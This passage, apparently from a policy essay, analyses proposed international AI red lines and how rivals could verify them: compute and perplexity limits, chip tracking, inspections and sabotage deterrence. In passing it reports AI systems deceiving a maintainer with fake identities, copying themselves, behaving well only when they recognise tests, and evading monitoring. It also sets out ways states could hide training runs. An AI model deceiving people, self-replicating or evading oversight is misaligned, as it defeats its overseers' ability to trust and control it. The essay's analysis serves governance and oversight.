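This commitment can be useful even though each side may give up little by promising what it would have done anyway. It can reassure a rival that might otherwise cut its own decision time out of fear, and it gives officials grounds to object when a contractor proposes to remove another human step.

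The argument is weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, though this may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine. A country with this fear has some reason to reveal an automated system, since a secret one can't deter an attack. Observers might therefore learn from the country itself that it had crossed the red line, although the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

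### A human who approves in seconds

Partial automation is the harder case. Suppose an AI system detects an attack, chooses the targets and writes the order, and a president has ten seconds to approve it. Or suppose AI alone judges whether an attack has begun, but the president then has ten minutes to decide what to do. The existing texts treat these cases differently.

| Wording | A machine launches alone | A president approves its plan in ten seconds | AI alone confirms the attack; a president takes ten minutes |
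| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Call: no AI authority over launches or critical command decisions | Breach | Probably allowed | Arguably a breach |
| Biden and Xi, 2024: human control over the decision | Breach | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022: human control over informing the decision too | Breach | Arguable | Breach |
| Bessent, 2026: a human involved in launching | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |

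Every text forbids the first case, which governments are least likely to choose. The texts differ on the cases that faster warning systems make more likely. Bessent's wording has the same flaw as a rule requiring a person in the research loop, because one person pressing a button is enough to satisfy either one.

Requiring a human to approve each shot may not prevent a machine's mistake from killing people. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to trust the system. A human approved the shot, which brought down the jet and killed both of its crew.

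Drafters could set a minimum time for deliberation, but any number of minutes would be arbitrary, and a state under attack would ignore it. A clearer rule is that nothing may launch unless a person acts to approve it. That would forbid a countdown that ends in a launch unless somebody stops it, but it would still allow a person to approve a launch in ten seconds.

That approval is only a formality unless the person has some way to tell when the machine is wrong. Petrov had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. The United States checks satellite warnings against radar for the same purpose, so governments could promise that at least one source of warning would not pass through the same AI as the others. A rival couldn't verify this promise, but it could ask about it in a nuclear-risk dialogue and learn something from vague answers.

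### Why autonomous weapons are harder

Bessent's wording does not restrict most autonomous weapons, because a general who orders an offensive is a human involved in launching it, whatever the drones do afterwards.

Campaigners need the word "meaningful" in the Global Call's line on human control of weapons because armed forces have used weapons with some autonomy for decades. A land mine explodes without anyone deciding to set it off, and the guns that defend warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A ban on all autonomy would cover weapons that many countries already own. Drafters therefore have to say how much control is enough for weapon use that happens thousands of times in a war, whereas a nuclear launch would involve one decision by a few people.

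Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering. The participants agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but they have not yet agreed on a definition of the weapons.

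States disagree about the word "lethal". Most want to drop it, because the rules could otherwise miss weapons that only wound people or destroy buildings. China, Russia, Israel and the United States want to keep it. States also disagree about whether a weapon must identify, select and attack targets by itself to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore want to require all three, since otherwise the rules might cover guided missiles. Other states, including Britain and New Zealand, think selecting a target already includes identifying it.

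Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to each state's interest in keeping certain weapons out of any future agreement. Schelling expected negotiators who dislike the obvious outcome to behave this way. The United States and China do agree on the word "lethal", but both prefer narrow rules.

China has told the group that it would support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started, and few generals would want one. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets commanders decide what is appropriate.

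In 2025, the chair of the talks won most states' endorsement for a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states also agree that the amount of control the law requires depends on the circumstances. This is sensible guidance for a military lawyer who knows the circumstances, but it is almost useless between rivals, because each can say that its own context called for less control. The United States denies that existing law requires such control, while Austria and Pakistan think it does.

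Many states favour a two-tier system that would ban autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. But the laws of war already forbid unlawful use of any weapon, so the ban would add something only if states agreed on a list of the weapons it covers, which they have not done.

### The drone that loses its signal

A drone pilot might choose an enemy truck and send a drone towards it. If the enemy jams the radio signal for the last kilometre, software keeps the drone on the truck until it hits. Most people would say that a human chose the target. After a software update, the pilot could send the same drone to an area and tell it to attack any truck it finds there. After another update, the drone could attack anyone carrying a rifle.

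The pilot has less control at each stage, but the drone looks the same from the ground. Its wreckage might not show which software was in use, and the army that launched it would hold the records. UN experts faced this problem in Libya. In 2021 they reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Their report did not establish whether a drone had picked out and attacked a person by itself, and the manufacturer said the Kargu-2 needed an operator.

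Militaries are also far more tempted to give up human control over drones than over nuclear launch. If an enemy can jam the link between pilot and drone, an army that insists on human control until the end will lose more drones and hit fewer targets. It would bear this disadvantage every day, with no way of checking whether the other side was also keeping humans in control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower rule, which would ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people but allow some that attack objects such as missiles or tanks. It is easier to tell people from objects than to judge the degree of human control. An army could still send a drone after a truck full of soldiers and claim that the truck was the target. But a drone attack on people on foot would be a clear breach if investigators could show that no one had chosen the victims.

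In September 2025, 42 states in the Geneva group said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the chair's draft. Others thought existing law was sufficient, and because the group acts only by consensus, any of them could block negotiations. The group's mandate ran only to the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference that November was the natural time to replace it with a mandate to negotiate. In 2023 Guterres had asked states to finish a binding agreement by 2026. According to Xinhua, he was still urging them to start negotiating one on 24 November 2026.

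States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could move negotiations from Geneva, where decisions require consensus, to the General Assembly, where they do not. The Assembly has passed three resolutions on these weapons since 2023. A group of states could also negotiate outside the UN, as others did to ban landmines and cluster bombs. Such a treaty might create some stigma, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those bans and would probably stay out of this one too.

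### Everyone opposes "mass surveillance"

On paper, the proposed line on surveillance and social scoring has the widest support. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against states using AI for either purpose. The Global Call counts all 193 member states as supporters. China was a member at the time. The United States was not, because it had left in 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but Trump later announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

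The recommendation is not binding and gives little guidance on where ordinary policing ends and mass surveillance begins. China's government could endorse it while running one of the largest camera networks in the world. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that police were using an app that flagged people for investigation for things like using too much electricity. Chinese officials called their measures there counter-terrorism.

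The European Union has tried to turn the general idea into rules that a court could apply. Its AI Act has prohibited a list of practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act defines one of these practices, social scoring, by its effects. Companies and public bodies may not rate people on their behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The Act also forbids inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

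The EU's AI Act does not generally ban mass surveillance. It forbids police from using live facial recognition in public, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police can also use facial recognition on recorded footage under looser rules. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses, so it leaves out the agencies that a rival state would worry about most.

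Even governments bound by the EU's AI Act can disagree about it. In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the Act, while the government said it was enforcing a law that protects children. The European Commission and the EU's court could settle that dispute. They have no such authority over Britain, which is outside the Union and lets police scan shoppers' faces from vans and compare them with a watchlist.

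The United States and China would disagree if tested on the same borderline cases of social scoring. Chinese courts blacklist people who ignore judgments, which stops them from buying plane tickets. The American government keeps a secret list of suspected terrorists who may not fly. Each government would call its own list law enforcement and could find reasons to call the other's social scoring. The Chinese town of Rongcheng is a much clearer case, because it gave every resident 1,000 points and then added or deducted points for good or bad conduct. But this was a local experiment, which a national government could give up without changing much else.

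A similar dispute arose inside the United States. Early in 2026, according to the Global Call, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter asking their companies to uphold the same limits. The campaigners see this as progress, and a supplier's refusal can make a project harder. But the surveillance limit protected Americans because it covered only "domestic" surveillance. Rival countries could hardly share a limit that each applied only to protect its own citizens.

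Outsiders eventually find out about surveillance, because cameras are visible and large programmes employ many people who might talk. But finding out is of limited use if people can't agree on what to call the activity. The American programme that collected nearly everyone's phone records ran for years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. People then argued about whether it was lawful and necessary, and the government denied that it was spying on ordinary Americans.

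Reciprocity doesn't work for domestic surveillance either, because a democracy cannot punish a rival's surveillance by spying on its own population. A government that watches its citizens gains power at home and loses nothing that another state was offering in exchange, so rival states would have almost no reason to keep an agreement. Laws like the European one can still protect people who live under them, and trade rules could keep surveillance products out of some markets.

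### Machines that pass as people

Governments with very different politics have already accepted most of the Global Call's red line against AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are human. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and in December 2025 its internet regulator proposed requiring companion chatbots to tell users they are not human. The European AI Act contains a similar duty, but as a transparency rule rather than a prohibited practice.

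These laws have different exceptions. The European duty does not apply where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and police may use undisclosed systems to investigate crimes if the law authorises it. But American, Chinese and European officials would probably agree about a sales bot that insists it is a real woman, though they would find it much harder to agree about a person who signs an email that AI wrote.

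A ban on impersonation also gives observers an advantage that the other limits on use do not, because the forbidden act takes place in front of a member of the public, although that person may not notice it. In 2025, researchers in San Diego had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI model at the same time, then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, people judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time.

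However, a business that deceives customers has to keep doing it. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the bot, through a strange mistake or a suspicious customer who records the call. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one exposure after n conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 1,000 conversations and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. A busy company could have 10,000 in a day. Journalists and regulators can also call the service themselves, without a warrant or a treaty.

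False accusations would do little damage. Without revealing any trade secrets, a company accused of using a bot can show an investigator the employee who answered.

Covert campaigns are harder to detect. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's members found out because the researchers told the moderators afterwards. An intelligence service would not have told anyone, so a state that wanted to influence a rival's election could cross this line with a fair chance of not being detected.

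The example's wording also protects only "users", but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived with fake identities in July was not using the model. A better rule would forbid an AI system to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" allows fiction and games in which the user has asked the system to play a person. Anyone could test a public service by asking whether it is human, and companies would lose little by obeying the rule, since a customer who asks usually suspects the answer already. The rule would not cover a bot that nobody thinks to question, so the duty to disclose at the start of a conversation would still be necessary.

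## Limits set by number, and what inspectors can check

Many of the proposed red lines depend on words like "meaningful", "serious" and "substantially", which each rival can interpret as it pleases. Lawmakers have often used numbers instead. A numerical limit lacks the difference in kind that Schelling thought a tacit agreement needs, since one more unit rarely matters. But two inspectors with the same measurements should agree on whether it has been crossed.

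### Counting operations

The usual numerical limit is a compute threshold, expressed as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. These laws allow developers to exceed the threshold but give those that do additional duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A treaty could turn the same number into a red line by prohibiting training above it.

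Anyone who knows how big a model is and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but below the American one. The 70-billion-parameter version, which copied itself in five of ten trials at Fudan, took about 6 × 10^24 operations and is below both.

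An inspector could check the answer against the hardware. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate the run would have lasted about ten weeks. A developer that declared a much smaller run would have to explain how it had used its chips for the rest of the time.

Even a numerical limit needs some definitions. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count failed runs, small experiments and the computing that other models use to generate training data. But accountants are good at settling questions of this kind.

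### Frontier models under the threshold

The bigger problem is that the number of training operations is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had set new standards of performance, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

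Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The company expects this change to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than a company's advice on regulation usually is.

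Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, though it would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws in several countries assumed AI would improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

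A fixed threshold therefore becomes less strict every year. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 about 25 months (2.1 years) from now, because 3^2.1 is about 10. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to forbid the same ability, and justify the new number each time.

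In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought this went too far, because Anthropic's statement was only about "most" models. Nesov guessed that the largest, such as Fable 5, had used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. On those guesses, a lower threshold could still cover the most capable models for a short time.

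### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by a different number, perplexity (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. In pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

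Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Perplexity also avoids the dispute over human involvement in AI research, because a model's score is the same whether people or AI agents designed it. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central request, for "common limits" that developers promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki expects the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and one possible milestone is a replacement for it.

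These limits could bind soon. Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The company's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after its November model at the recent rate, or almost a year and a half after it at the old rate.

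If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of 0.693, which is within Pachocki's range. "No model with a perplexity below 2" would be easy to remember and to defend against proposals to change the limit slightly, for example to 1.97.

The number depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 7 on the same passage. A company that divides the passage into 10 tokens reports 0.7 per token, while one that divides it into 14 reports 0.5. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared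 test set. But the limit of 2 would lose its appeal, because the same models would score differently per character.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article, compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability.

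| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

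A limit on loss might still slow companies down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with the same perplexity and found that they had improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

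Companies could also raise a model's loss to make it look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, even if it were brilliant in every other way. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a small change to the training objective. Kaplan adds that customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could raise it without losing sales. To get a lower score on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, so rivals should prefer measures of this kind.

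Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only when it thought it was being tested. OpenAI has evidence that stronger pretraining also carries a danger, since models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

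Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would go on discovering better methods while the cap kept them from using those methods, so a company that broke the cap after a year could jump ahead much further than one that broke it on the first day. In the repeated game described earlier, the payoff from secretly breaking the cap therefore grows for as long as both sides comply, and so does the chance of detection needed to deter them. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods, but they still think the simple cap is better than nothing if an independent body judges compliance.

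Anthropic proposes to track four measures together: loss, the abilities of finished models, their ability to escape monitoring, and the share of the company's research done by AI. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow. A company might also wait some days after training a new model before using it for research. The four measures would describe the danger much better than perplexity does, but, as in Schelling's cluttered tax puzzle, each party can argue for the one that suits it.

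### Can law make a number focal?

Schelling thought round numbers attract negotiators even when there is no other reason to choose them. He wrote that a car salesman who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically begging the customer to take off the $7.63.

The number 10^26 has shown some of this staying power. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators in California and New York needed a threshold and put the same number in their laws, which companies and other legislators already knew.

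However, the law has produced two round numbers, 10^26 in America and 10^25 in Europe. Anybody who finds 10^26 too strict or too lax can point out that Europe chose a different number, and players in Schelling's map game did badly when several crossroads looked equally prominent. Moving American law to 10^25, as Anthropic suggests, would leave only one number but would also show that legislators can change it. Nobody has yet had to stop at either number. A company gives up little by filing a report, so its compliance is weak evidence that a rival state would give up a powerful model.

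The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is better evidence. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Nothing special happens at 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant earthquake recordings, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than Nevada's, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, though many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and in 1990 the treaty took effect with new rules for on-site measurement.

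Both countries apparently kept to an arbitrary numerical limit for more than 14 years before the treaty took effect, which counts against the strictest reading of Schelling. But they argued about compliance until they could measure the same explosion in the same way. A limit on AI training would need a comparable shared method of measurement.

### Finding data centres

Two reports describe how states could check such a limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into confirming that a country's declared computing is what it claims and that it has no undeclared computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China might check each other. Both reports deal mainly with large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands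 of AI chips running for several months.

Outsiders can already find the largest data centres and compare them without sending in inspectors. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

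That estimate covers only capacity, so it doesn't show how Huawei uses the chips. Even at 7 per cent, Horinger may still be large enough to matter. Colossus 2's builders planned for more than 500,000 chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, 7 per cent of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks.

Electricity use gives a similar upper limit. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 100-megawatt site can hold about 70,000 chips. At the rate of Meta's chips, they could reach 10^26 operations in 41 days, or in 81 days at half that rate. An outside observer can tell that the site could cross a training limit this year, but not whether it has.

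Small sites are much harder to find. About 2,500 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in four months using only 3.5 megawatts, too little for the site to stand out in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart also expect that states trying to cheat would spread a run over many sites. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each could perform 10^26 operations in two months if their operators could link them efficiently.

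For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement to stronger methods. The pictures are available now and could help reveal a large secret project, including one to automate AI research. They would be useless for checking compliance with the limits on power-seeking, deception or nuclear launch.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for buildings. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record them as they leave and follow them to their owners. At each declared data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. For chips that already exist, inspectors would have to rely on an initial declaration, which would omit smuggled chips.

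A chip could also report its location by answering messages from several servers around the world, which would time its replies. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, a computer near the servers could answer for the chip while it was elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think most chips would need better protection against tampering first.

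Inspectors would have to count computing outside the famous laboratories as well. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. The rest belonged to other companies and governments, any of which could rent some of it to a developer that had reached its limit.

Counting chips can't show that anyone has crossed a red line, except one against owning undeclared chips. But if inspectors know that a country has a million chips, they know the maximum amount of computing they have to account for.

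### What are the chips doing?

To show that it had not broken a training limit, a data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would verify as much of the register as they could, then work out whether the unverified chip time was enough for a forbidden run. At Meta's rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. The table shows how much of a site's work inspectors would have to verify over 90 days to rule out a run of that size.

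| Chips at the site | For a limit of 10^25 | For a limit of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 68% | None (the site is too small) |
| 100,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold to catch more models therefore makes inspection much harder. A dishonest operator could also spread a forbidden run over several periods, so the true requirements are stricter than these.

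Inspectors could verify an entry in the register by repeating part of the training it records. They would start from a copy of the model saved midway through training, run the next stretch themselves, and check that they got the same result. They would need to repeat only a small share of the training. If a company had falsified a tenth of its entries, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But the company would have to hand over its model and data, so inspectors would have to work in a small data centre that both governments trusted not to leak. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

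Inspectors could do some of the checking with devices attached to the chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a power meter would show whether the chips were working harder than declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add versions of both to existing data centres. Neither device is ready, though, and states could probably get round them until researchers solve several technical problems.

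Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler device that limits how much data can leave a group of chips. Answering users' questions sends out little data, while training across many groups requires them to exchange huge amounts. A group of 128 chips with a slow connection to the outside could therefore serve customers but not join a large training run. Manufacturers could probably make the device with small changes to existing equipment. Reinforcement learning may make this limit less effective, because much of it consists of a model producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers.

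These methods suit limits on training best. They would also help enforce the narrow rule that nobody may start a training run for a new model without a signed order, since inspectors could compare the orders with the runs in the register. If operators had to account for the time of every chip in a data centre, inspectors would also find a copy that an AI system had started there without permission, though not one on somebody's home computer.

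### Testing a model without seeing it

To check red lines about weapons and cyberattacks, inspectors need to know what a rival's model can do, but the rival won't want to hand it over. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that hides a program's data while it runs, even from the computer's owner. The inspectors' tests would run on the developer's model in this mode, and the only output would be results that both sides had agreed to release.

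The inspectors would also have to confirm that they had tested the right model. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. Inspectors would check that the model they tested had the same code as the one normally run in the data centre.

Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of these tools soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Better security would not settle how much help with a weapon is "substantial", or stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test. The method is more promising for narrow abilities such as self-copying, where the result is yes or no.

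Inspection also creates risks. A device that can report on a chip might also be able to switch it off, and a government that controlled many of these devices could disable a rival's economy or its own critics' computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could begin them soonest. They also cover more red lines than any device does. An engineer might know that a laboratory had let agents take over its research, that a model had escaped, or that a ministry had connected software to its nuclear launch system. Deception by a model is an exception, because the model may deceive the staff too.

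How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people independently had a one-in-200 chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. With 20 people it would be about 10 per cent. A laboratory whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people who might talk, so AI could make its own development harder to observe.

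The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against expecting loyal or frightened staff to reveal much. It employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments had no detailed account of it from a senior insider until a laboratory director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Inspectors could interview staff, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but an official with a family at home has good reasons to lie. Spying doesn't require the other government's consent, but a state that learns of a violation this way often can't show its evidence to anyone else.

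Baker and colleagues think several of these methods together could eventually make states confident about each other's large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart are similarly hopeful if governments will accept physical inspections in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. The Chinese and American governments have not agreed to any inspections, so some strategists have looked for a way to manage without them.

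### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could give that state power over them. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack data centres through their computers and power supplies, and finally bomb them. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The paper argues that the major powers are already in roughly this position, since a large data centre is hard to defend.

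*Refining MAIM*, discussed earlier, tried to improve this proposal by adding a clear red line. The proposal requires no treaty or trust, but rivals must notice a bid in time.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focused on that requirement in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can watch chips and data centres, but a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm, which cannot be photographed. A state could miss a rival's real attempt at such an advance, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack a rival that had done nothing unusual.

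A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance that a rival notices a bid in time, and s the chance that its sabotage then works. Suppose a successful bid is worth G to the state that makes it and being sabotaged costs it L. The state does better not to try if

p × s ≥ G/(G + L)

If the gain from success (G) equals the loss from sabotage (L), and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, rivals must notice at least 62.5 per cent of bids. If G is four times L, they must notice every bid. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the contest between great powers might well put G at more than four times L.

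In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not require perfect observation or an exact line, since the nuclear powers have deterred each other for decades without either. Defenders can add that AI companies are easy to spy on, because they have thousands of employees and use ordinary office software, and that a serious bid would still need many chips.

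These replies are partly persuasive. The formula requires a good chance of detection, not certainty, unless the prize is enormous. Vagueness can even help, because a state that doesn't know exactly when its rivals would attack may stay further from the limit. But nuclear deterrence mostly concerns attacks that the victim could hardly miss, while here the aim is to deter a research project. Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the argument about chips, since frontier models from fairly small training runs are harder to identify. And METR could not measure the acceleration of research precisely after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, so a foreign spy would be very unlikely to do better.

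False alarms are also far more dangerous than under a treaty. A government that wrongly suspects a treaty breach can ask for an inspection or stop complying itself. Under this proposal, it might bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how they would escalate and being more open about their projects. Openness would also help inspectors. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to scatter its chips among small sites that neither inspectors nor saboteurs can find.
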